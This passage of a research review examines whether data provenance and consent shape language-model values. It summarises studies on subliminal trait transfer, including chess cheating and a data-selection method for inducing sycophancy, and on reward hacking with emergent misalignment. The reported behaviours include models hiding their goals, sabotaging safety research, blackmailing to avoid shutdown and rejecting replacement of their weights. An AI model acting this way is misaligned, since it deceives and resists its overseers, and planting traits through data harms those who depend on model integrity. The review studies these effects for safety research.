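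A developer could train a model on pirated books and use the same charter and judge. If Apertus respects people's choices, the charter explains this more directly than the opt-outs do. The judge's makers published its weights but not its training data, so the team may have taught these values with help from a model trained on text that people never agreed to share.

### How models judge consent

If kimty is right that models trained without consent learned to disregard it, we would expect them to give consent little weight when judging other people's conduct. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024) provide a partial test in *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*. They asked GPT-4o-mini and six versions of Tulu 2, an open model, to rate scenarios in which a household device passes on information about its owner. For example, a fitness tracker might send its owner's heart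 rate to a doctor, an internet provider or an intelligence agency. The scenarios also included conditions, such as that the owner had consented or that the recipient would use the data for advertising.

The models' answers often changed with the wording of a question or the order of the options. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu therefore gave each scenario to the Tulu models in 11 wordings with three orders of the rating scale, and to GPT-4o-mini in three wordings. They kept a rating only when most of a model's answers agreed on it.

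Most of the models rated it unacceptable for a fitness tracker or a digital assistant to send information to intelligence agencies, but somewhat acceptable if the owner had consented. Consent strongly influenced the ratings in general. The Tulu versions without safety training also showed this pattern, so safety training alone can't explain it.

These models almost certainly learned from a lot of scraped text, and few of its writers would have given explicit permission. The result therefore counts against the simple version of kimty's claim. A weaker version could still be true, because a model trained with permission might give consent even more weight, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu had no such model to compare. They also recorded the models' ratings, which may not match how the models act.

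The ratings also varied between models that had learned from similar data. The ordinary Tulu models rated it strongly acceptable for a tracker to post its owner's eating habits on the owner's social media accounts when a privacy policy allowed it. Quantised copies, which store the same weights less precisely to save memory, rated it strongly unacceptable. Quantisation is applied after training, so this is some evidence that procedure can alter a model's judgements about privacy, and the change could make those judgements stricter or looser. Some of the reversals may be noise, given how sensitive the models were to wording.

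Scraped text can teach respect for consent because it includes privacy laws, advice columns and arguments about medical ethics, all of which support asking permission first. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suspect that the ratings reflect such texts, but they did not trace the ratings to particular documents.

The arithmetic of prediction shows how strongly a model picks this up. Suppose a share *c* of the passages about using someone's property say that one should ask, and the model gives probability *q* to that continuation. Its average loss is

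$$-c\log q - (1-c)\log(1-q)$$

This is lowest when *q* equals *c*. If 80% of the passages favour asking, training pushes the model towards saying so 80% of the time. The authors' permission makes no difference, as with the licensed and pirated books.

Honouring refusals could weaken a model's support for consent, because people who care about permission may be more likely to refuse it to AI developers. Suppose, as an invented example, that 800 passages say one should ask before using other people's work and 200 say there is no need. If 30% of the first group and 5% of the second are withdrawn, 560 and 190 passages remain, and the share in favour of asking falls from 80% to about 75%. Refusals might follow a different pattern. To test this directly, researchers could take Fan and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models, train both as assistants in the same way, and ask each the same questions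 about consent.

### Paying authors after training

Developers can also compensate authors after training a model. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case that authors brought after the company downloaded millions of books from the pirate libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror.

Before the settlement, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of the authors' work to train Claude was fair use, which needs no permission under US copyright law. But PetaPixel's *Anthropic to Pay $1.5 Billion in Landmark AI Copyright Settlement with Authors* (2025) reports that he found Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than seven million pirated books in a central library. According to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), he held that AI companies may train on books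 they have legally bought. Under this ruling, a developer that bought a copy of a novel could lawfully train on it even if the author objected.

Under the settlement, Anthropic pays about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books and destroys the files it downloaded and its copies of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025). Courthouse News reports that Anthropic must destroy the original files within 30 days after final judgment. Neither duty requires Anthropic to retrain a model, so any model that had learned from the books would answer users as before.

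The payments compensate authors, but they can't retroactively give Anthropic the permission it lacked when it downloaded the books. AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* describes the deal as settling claims about use up to 25 August 2025, without covering future training or model outputs. If so, authors gave up their claims over that use but did not grant a licence.

The settlement covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, according to *Anthropic motion for final approval* (2026). An author who never registered her book gets nothing, even if Anthropic downloaded it. Class members didn't each have to agree to the settlement, because the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) certifies the class under a rule that binds every member who doesn't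 opt out. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals since then.

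## Traces of the model that wrote the training data

Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote, which is called distillation. Even when this text looks neutral, it can change the new model's dispositions in a way that depends on which model wrote it. This is the best evidence that the source of training data can shape a model's values.

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait generates data unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model trained on this data acquires the trait. In their best-known experiment, a teacher with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a student trained on the lists developed the same preference.

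### Number sequences and favourite animals

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student:

1. The teacher gets a system prompt such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time."
2. It continues thousands of short sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, leaving 10,000 examples.
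4. A fresh copy of the model trains on these examples without seeing the teacher's system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Under Qwen's default system prompt, a student of a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned them in up to 50.4%, depending on how many weights the researchers trained.

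Training on any list of numbers might disturb a model's answers, so testing the effect requires a control in which only the writer of the data differs. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) ran one using a skill instead of a preference. They trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 everyday instructions, after removing anything that mentioned spelling or letter counting. A student trained on the answers counted letters correctly 44.1% of the time, up from 27.3%. A second student, trained with the same settings and random seed on the ordinary model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%.

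The team also tested a disposition that matters more for safety, cheating at computer chess. They steered a teacher to cheat, for example by overwriting the position on the board, and had it write 100,000 number sequences. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of an unsteered teacher, or of teachers steered in random directions, cheated in at most 7.3%. Besides the numbers, the students in this experiment saw the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, whereas in the letter-counting experiment the text alone was enough.

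A student can acquire a trait that appears only under certain conditions. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name. Students trained on number sequences and the teacher's probabilities answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on others. Training on the numbers alone produced a rate of at most 17.0% and required millions of sequences.

The effect usually fails when teacher and student come from unrelated base models. Cloud and colleagues found that a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on answers from the letter-counting Qwen teacher, it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since it scored 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly.

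### Why imitation moves a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why shared starting weights matter. A simplified version considers a single small training step. Let θ<sub>0</sub> be the weights that teacher and student both start from, and suppose that acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let *f* be the model's outputs on the training inputs, and *J* the matrix of output derivatives, which gives the change in each output for a tiny change in each weight. The trait then changes the teacher's outputs by approximately

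$$f(\theta_0 + \Delta) - f(\theta_0) \approx J\Delta$$

The student, still at θ<sub>0</sub>, trains to match these outputs. If its loss is half the squared error, the gradient is −*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ, and one step of size η moves the student by

$$\eta\, J^{\mathsf T} J \Delta$$

The inner product of this step with Δ is

$$\Delta^{\mathsf T}\big(\eta\, J^{\mathsf T} J \Delta\big) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

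A squared length is never negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. The squared length is zero only if, to this approximation, the trait did not change the teacher's outputs on the training inputs. If the teacher acquired its trait through a gradient step on some other loss, Δ points in the direction that lowers that loss fastest. A small student step with a positive inner product with Δ then also lowers that loss, even though the student never trains on it.

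The two-weight model illustrates this. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0), and the trait is a high output for the inputs (1, 0). The teacher acquires the trait when its weights change to (1, 0). The student is trained only to match the teacher on the inputs (1, 2), for which the teacher's output has risen from 0 to 1. A step of size 0.1 moves the student's weights to (0.1, 0.2), so its output for the inputs (1, 0) rises to 0.1. If training continues until the student matches the teacher on (1, 2), its weights end at (0.2, 0.4) and it has acquired a fifth of the trait.

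The guarantee disappears if the student starts from different weights. Let *J*<sub>T</sub> and *J*<sub>S</sub> be the derivatives for the teacher and the student. Compared with training on the same teacher before it had the trait, the student's first step changes by η*J*<sub>S</sub><sup>T</sup>*J*<sub>T</sub>Δ. The inner product of this change with Δ is

$$\eta\,(J_S\Delta)^{\mathsf T}(J_T\Delta)$$

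This can be positive, negative or zero. Even if it is positive, the student may not acquire the trait, because a weight change that gives one model a preference for owls may have a different effect in another.

The theorem does not cover training over many steps, which is how real models are trained. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied a whole training run, using a small network with ten outputs for recognising digits and three spare outputs. The teacher was trained to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised real digits with 55% accuracy on average.

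The student's training steps were almost perpendicular to the direction that would have improved digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but 78% of them pointed slightly towards it. When Kitkana and Arora removed this slight alignment from every step, digit recognition accuracy fell to 10%, about what guessing would give, though the student still learned to match the spare outputs just as well.

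### What the trace consists of

The teacher's trait changes which numbers it writes, in ways a reader would not notice. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the effect to "divergence tokens", the rare positions at which teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Leaving those positions out of training mostly prevented the transfer.

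*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how training on such numbers could give a student a preference for cats. A system prompt about cats shifts the teacher's internal states in a fairly constant direction, much as a steering vector would, and training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher's internal states while it wrote the numbers, but left the system prompt in place, students acquired almost none of the preference.

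This also helps explain why some traits do not transfer, and why transfer fails between some pairs of models. Steering Qwen towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not change its favourite animal, and students did not acquire those preferences from numbers either. Different models also represent the same idea in different directions. Steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote with the same trait, so training OLMo on those numbers would not push it in that direction.

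In some models, the trace can be as simple as how often certain numbers occur. Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across its answers, which kept each number's frequency but destroyed the order. The effect on GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply. Tang, Anand and Paulo got a different result with small base models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only the frequencies of the first numbers in its answers. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

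### How much the starting weights matter

Tang and colleagues also tested which parts of their history a teacher and student need to share. Their Pythia models had 160 million weights and differed in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. For each combination, they trained many students under different settings and counted how many gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table also gives the successful students' median gain over their matched controls, in percentage points.

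| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was much stronger when the teacher and student were the same model, but it also occurred between different models. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language, so they may overstate how much transfer would happen in practice. Transfer also depended on which model was the teacher. In a version of the experiment that used the teacher's probabilities, the Pythia model with 160 million weights passed its preference for bears to every larger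 one up to 2.8 billion weights, but picked up little from any of them.

*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) found that a student digit-recognition network could pick up its teacher's trace even when their hidden layers started from entirely different random numbers, provided that their output layers were compatible. Shared starting weights are therefore one way to make a student sensitive to the teacher's trace, and probably the most common in practice.

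Other parts of the training procedure also affect whether a student picks up the trace. Nief and colleagues found the effect when they used LoRA, which trains a set of weights added to the model. It disappeared if that set was too large or too small, or if they trained all the model's weights instead. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary.

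Some of these acquired preferences depend too heavily on one prompt to count as values, which have to be stable across situations. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers had the same default system prompt during training and testing. When it was tested with no system prompt, it mentioned wolves in 12.9% of its answers. The chess result is stronger evidence about values, because students trained only on numbers cheated in a long, multi-step task.

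### Choosing data can leave a trace too

A trait can also enter a dataset without its teacher writing a single word of it. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* describes a way to do this by choosing examples from an existing set of preference pairs. Suppose someone wants to make models sycophantic. They give a scoring model a system prompt *s* that asks for sycophancy and calculate how much this prompt strengthens its preference for the response *y*<sup>+</sup>, which the dataset marks as preferred, over the rejected response *y*<sup>−</sup>:

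$$w = \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x, s)}{p(y^- \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)}$$

If the preferred response is twice as likely as the rejected one without the prompt and six times as likely with it, *w* is log 3, or about 1.1. A model is then trained with DPO on the pairs with the highest scores, adjusted for length.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used this method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* to choose 25,000 pairs from about 740,000. Models trained with DPO on these pairs became more sycophantic than models trained on a random selection, and a different selection made models more misaligned. These traits passed readily to students from unrelated model families, unlike a preference for owls hidden in number sequences.

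Provenance records for such a dataset need to include who selected the examples and by what rule, because even an accurate record of who wrote every pair would not show the cause of the sycophancy.

### National opinions in neutral conversations

Human preferences might leave similar traces. To test this, researchers took ratings of chatbot responses from people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They kept only conversations that had nothing to do with politics or values. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of a small Qwen model on about 600 preference pairs from each country. Finally, they gave all four models questions from international opinion surveys and compared the answers with those of people in each country.

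The models' opinions did not reliably match those of the people who had trained them. The American and British models matched their own countries' opinions slightly better than other countries', and the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs slightly worse, but all four differences were small enough to be due to chance. The models did develop slightly different styles. For instance, the American model used more colons and the British one used more question marks.

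This is weak evidence against such transfer, because the model had only half a billion weights and saw few examples. There is also less reason to expect transfer from Chilean volunteers to Qwen, because the derivation for a small training step assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights.

### Screening the data and recording its origin

Checking each example's content is a poor defence against these effects. In the wolf experiment, the program had removed everything except numbers. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed more generally that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

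Looking for a pattern across the whole dataset works better. Hu and colleagues search for the system prompt under which the original model would best predict the data. Their method first finds a string of artificial tokens that improves the predictions, then has the model put this string into words. On number sequences from teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, it produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When GPT-5.4-mini instead proposed prompts from examples of the data, none of them named the animal.

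The method also detected the teacher's trait in data that barely changed the student. Two Llama models showed almost no new preference after ordinary training on such numbers, but they acquired one when Hu and colleagues trained only the weights that turn tokens into the model's internal states. So a dataset that proved harmless with one training procedure may be harmful with another.

These results give developers a reason to record where model-written data came from, but the model's name is not enough. The teacher that preferred wolves was an ordinary Qwen model with an unusual system prompt, so a record that listed only "Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct" would not distinguish its data from harmless data. A useful record would identify the exact weights, the system prompt, any steering and the rule for selecting examples. It should also cover the teacher's own training. Tang and colleagues trained models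 to prefer bears using documents that stated the preference at the start or at the end. The teachers were about equally biased, but those trained on documents that stated it at the start passed on much less of the bias.

A developer with such a record could test the teacher for bad dispositions before using its data, or have an unrelated model answer the same prompts. Switching models would reduce the risk of transfer but not eliminate it.

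The record of which model wrote the data has no effect on the student's weights. If someone falsely credited the wolf-loving teacher's numbers to an ordinary model, every gradient would stay the same and the student would still come to like wolves. The teacher influences the student through the content of the data, by changing the numbers in the file. That influence could be good or bad, since the derivation applies equally to an unusually honest teacher and one that cheats at chess.

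## What a model is told about its own training

A model can also learn about its own origins, because developers train models on news stories, court documents and forum posts about AI companies. This is the remaining way that facts about training can shape a model's values.

A report and the fact it describes are separate. Suppose four developers train on the same million books. Two have licences from the authors and two used a pirate site. In each pair, one developer adds an article saying that the authors agreed, and the other adds an article saying that they did not. If everything else matches, the two models trained on the first article end up with the same weights, even though the article is true of one and false of the other. With *D* for the rest of the training data, *R* for the report and *F* for the fact,

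$$P(\theta \mid D, R, F) = P(\theta \mid D, R)$$

Facts often cause reports. An act of piracy, for example, could lead to a lawsuit and then to news stories, which could influence a model that later trains on them. But a convincing hoax in the same words would influence the model equally.

A developer can also tell a model about its training in a prompt. A prompt used during training affects every update, and the clearest experiments on this question use such prompts.

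### Reward hacking under two prompts

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the developer meant to reward. For example, a model given a coding problem might write a program that exits before the tests run, so no test can fail.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models learned to cheat and also became broadly misaligned when trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that allowed such cheating. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, described some of the results to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026). When a user asked about its goals, a model might reason that it really wanted as much reward as possible but that people would dislike this answer, and then tell the user that it aimed to be helpful and harmless. When the researchers had a model help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried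 to sabotage the work.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also trained models with a system prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. These models still cheated, but *Conditional misalignment* reports that their broader misalignment was 75% to 90% lower in tests without that prompt. Anthropic has started using this technique, called inoculation prompting, to train Claude.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the result with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. One of their inoculation prompts included the statement "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." They then measured misalignment in simulated conversations and in two workplace scenarios, one where the model could blackmail someone and one where it could frame a colleague for breaking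 the law.

Models that learned to cheat without the prompt became more misaligned, while those trained with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit, so the effect may depend on the model or the setup.

A developer who considered cheating unacceptable could add the same sentence to the prompt without meaning it and get the same updates.

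### Why asking for a trait can reduce it

Two groups introduced inoculation prompting in 2025, in papers that share a main title. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a simple theory of why it works. As with preventive steering, the weights have less to learn if something else already produces the rewarded behaviour. In symbols,

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_0 + k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

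Here *T*<sub>0</sub> is how strongly the model normally shows the trait, *T*<sub>s</sub> is how strongly the model shows it with the instruction, and *T*\* is the level that training rewards. The constant *k* is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts.

Suppose a model's answers score 2 out of 10 for brevity, training rewards a score of 8, and *k* is 1. Without an instruction, training raises brevity from 2 to 8. If the training prompt asks for short answers and the model already scores 7 with that instruction, training adds only 1 point. Once the developer removes the instruction, the model scores 3. If the instruction had produced a score of 9, training would have lowered brevity by 1 point, and the model would have scored 1 without the instruction.

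Wichers and colleagues tried this with training that favoured playful, brief answers. When they asked for brevity during training, the model became almost as playful as it did under a neutral prompt, but its answers became hardly any briefer. In another case, too strong an instruction made a trait weaker than before, as the formula predicts.

This doesn't fully explain MacDiarmid and colleagues' result, because their models kept cheating. The researchers propose that models learn from pretraining text to associate cheating with bad character, so reinforcing cheating also reinforces bad character. A prompt that permits cheating breaks the association, since a well-behaved assistant could also cheat if its developers had said it was fine.

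### Whether the trait is gone or hidden

Evans told Qureshi that common fixes for emergent misalignment may hide it. His team tested this with a dataset of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. A version of GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% normal ones gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A model trained on this kind of data might suggest stealing cargo from ships when asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry.

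Inoculation prompts can leave similar triggers. *Conditional misalignment* describes training GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The questions about these facts all asked for the same unusual answer format. When later questions used that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time when given the training prompt.

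Some of the models also called themselves Hitler under other system prompts, including one that told them to be funny when roleplaying and even one that told them never to adopt unexpected characters. Tan and colleagues (2025), in the other paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found something similar in models trained on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models seemed well behaved under ordinary prompts, but telling them that they wrote insecure code brought back some of the misalignment.

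Based on these results, inoculation seems to change when a model shows a disposition more than it changes the model's values. Even if a user never types the training prompt, a similar prompt could bring out the disposition, and nobody can list all the similar prompts.

The objection may be weaker for Anthropic's use of the method. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own responses, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' models also reasoned in writing before answering. *Conditional misalignment* tested these conditions separately, using models trained to give false answers to trivia questions. Under the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's false answers, but 11.6% after training on its own. Adding written reasoning to DeepSeek-V3.1's training data lowered the rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier run without it. These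 tests used supervised fine-tuning, so they only approximate reinforcement learning.

### Telling the model beforehand

An inoculation prompt has to be present during the training it is supposed to affect. Jose and Stastny asked whether a developer could instead teach a model in advance that reward hacking is acceptable. Using a method called synthetic document fine-tuning, they generated about 56,000 documents, including articles on how exploits help developers find and fix weaknesses, and trained Llama 3.3 on them before the coding tasks.

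The model seemed to accept the message. It described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debate and approved of examples of its own cheating. After the coding tasks, however, it was more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without the documents or an inoculation prompt. Its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. The documents also made it learn to cheat faster.

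Documents can affect later learning as intended. Jose and Stastny used them to link reward hacking with particular ethical positions, and models that learned to cheat then adopted those positions. They suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

A developer can't predict how a statement about training will affect a model by asking whether the model agrees with it. The documents and the prompt contained similar messages, but the documents increased misalignment and the prompt reduced it.

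### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

Documents have worked better when they explain behaviour that a developer is about to teach. A team led by Chloe Li at the Anthropic Fellows Program calls this approach Model Spec Midtraining, after the specifications in which companies describe how their models should behave. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes the team's main example.

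Li and colleagues trained two identical models on documents that explained why a model would have certain tastes in cheese. One model's documents attributed the tastes to pro-American values, and the other's attributed them to affordability. Both models were then fine-tuned on the same statements of those tastes, such as liking cream cheese and disliking Brie de Meaux. Afterward, the first model took more pro-American positions on policy, and the second preferred accessible products in unrelated areas such as art and fashion.

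The two-weight model shows how this can happen. Let the first input stand for how American a product is and the second for how affordable it is. Cream cheese is both, so its inputs are (1, 1), and fine-tuning teaches the model to give it a score of 2. Suppose the pro-American documents leave the weights at (1, 0) and the affordability documents leave them at (0, 1). Each model then predicts 1 for cream cheese, and fine-tuning raises both weights by the same amount until the prediction reaches 2:

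$$(1, 0) \to (1.5,\ 0.5) \qquad\qquad (0, 1) \to (0.5,\ 1.5)$$

Both models now score cream cheese correctly. For an expensive American product, with inputs (1, −1), the first predicts 1 and the second predicts −1. The cheese examples are consistent with either reason, and the documents determine which one the model applies to other products.

Neither reason had to be true, since Li and colleagues could attach either one to the same statements and each had its own effect. The documents did have to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, because mentioning the two together was not enough.

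The team also tested the method on scenarios in which an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and could use blackmail or espionage to prevent this. Misaligned behaviour fell from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B. Deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method, reduced it only to 14% and 48%, respectively.

Li and colleagues found that specifications that gave reasons for their rules worked better than lists of rules. Models that had learned only rules sometimes used them as excuses, for instance by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. The researchers did not test whether the improvement lasts through reinforcement learning.

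### Teaching reasons to Claude

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied similar scenarios with Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant could have done something unethical to further its goal but did not. Misaligned behaviour on the test scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new transcripts under a system prompt that encouraged careful ethical thinking, and removed the prompt before training. The assistant in these transcripts still behaved well, but more often explained its decisions in terms of its values. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%.

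A larger set of such transcripts, of about 85 million tokens, reduced the rate to about 1%. A different dataset, in which users faced the ethical dilemmas and the assistant advised them, did equally well with 3 million tokens. The model trained on it also behaved better on a broader audit, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass one kind of test.

Kutasov and colleagues reversed inoculation prompting by putting a ruthless instruction before well-behaved answers during training. This reduced misalignment more than training on the same answers without the instruction. In the formula for inoculation, the instruction moves the model further from the behaviour that training rewards, so the weights have to change more to produce that behaviour.

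The team also trained a model on documents describing Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and they were clearly fictional, so their effect didn't depend on any AI system having behaved as they described.

The model's behavior also depended on which character it took itself to be playing. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to commit sabotage when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, the models answered questions about what Claude believed differently from questions that asked "what do you think".

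### Pretraining on text about AI

Much of the text about AI in a model's training data, including science fiction and warnings about AI risk, was not written to train models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues tested whether such text could make a model behave as it describes. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. They then had each model choose between an aligned and a misaligned option in a range of scenarios, such as one in which an AI could make its successor loyal to itself.

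| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the data. They covered the same scenarios as the article questions, so the textbook questions are a better test of whether a model had learned anything general. Documents about aligned AI had a large effect on answers to the textbook questions, and documents about misaligned AI had none.

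Part of the difference survived post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned option on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on text about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

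OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same kinds of documents on a model similar to its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI and another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, then gave both the same reasoning training. The copies differed as expected on Tice and colleagues' questions, but by less than in the original study. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, neither copy was consistently better. The copy trained on documents about misaligned AI did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

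Unrelated training can also weaken what a model learns from documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an eight-billion-weight Llama model on documents that associated being a helpful AI assistant with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison favoured the first model, which saw about 27 times as many relevant tokens. Its advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 ordinary examples.

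Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. That could explain the different results, as could the different documents and tests.

Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A few reports about a model's origin, scattered through trillions of training tokens, would probably shape its character less than training designed for that purpose.

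### News that the books were pirated

Kimty suggests that future systems may recognise the injustice of how they were made. For this to change a model's values, the model would have to learn that its developer took text without permission, recognise that this was part of how it was made, and become inclined to act differently as a result.

A model can easily learn about its training, since many articles discuss the subject. It is less certain that the model will apply this information to itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about their own behaviour with their predictions about AI assistants in general. It found that models mostly predict their own behaviour from a general theory of how AI behaves, with a bias in their own favour. A model might therefore describe a piracy case accurately without treating it as a fact about itself.

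Experiments show that training a model to describe itself differently can change what it does. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on different accounts of what "I" refers to: the model's weights, a single running process, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. The researchers taught each account with 1,200 short dialogues, which they screened to remove any preferences, intentions or value judgements.

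The models then made decisions about proposed changes to themselves. Those that had learned they were their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to replace the weights and delete every copy. They approved being shut down 74% of the time if an identical copy kept running (compared with 47% for the original models), but only 18% of the time if an unrelated model would take over.

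Beliefs about ability can have similar effects. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models to respond like a person who felt either capable or incapable. Both versions could answer about the same number of questions correctly. But when they were allowed to say "I don't know", the "incapable" version said it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both had answered correctly without that option. The beliefs persisted when the models went back to acting as assistants, but were weaker.

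These experiments make it plausible that a model's belief about its origin could affect its behaviour, but they don't show which way. A model that learned its developer had pirated books might treat taking without asking as normal for an AI company. Or it might become more careful with other people's work, especially if the articles it read about Anthropic's settlement with authors presented the downloads as wrong. The cheese experiment suggests that the explanation in the text would matter a great deal, and Jose and Stastny's results suggest that even a carefully chosen explanation can backfire.

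There seems to be no published experiment on how a model behaves after being told that its training data was pirated. One could test this by giving three copies of the same base model documents that differ in only a few sentences. The first copy would read that its own developer took books without permission, the second that its developer had licences for them, and the third that a different company took them without permission. All three would then go through the same post-training and answer questions about using other people's work.

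A difference between the first two copies would show that the reports affected the model's dispositions. The third copy would help separate the model's belief about itself from a general lesson about piracy. The researchers would also need to repeat the runs with different seeds and check that any difference persists when nobody mentions books.

If a model did improve from reading that every author had agreed to the use of their work, a developer could get the same benefit from false documents saying so. Authors who had not agreed would still have their complaint, and the model might repeat the false account to its users.
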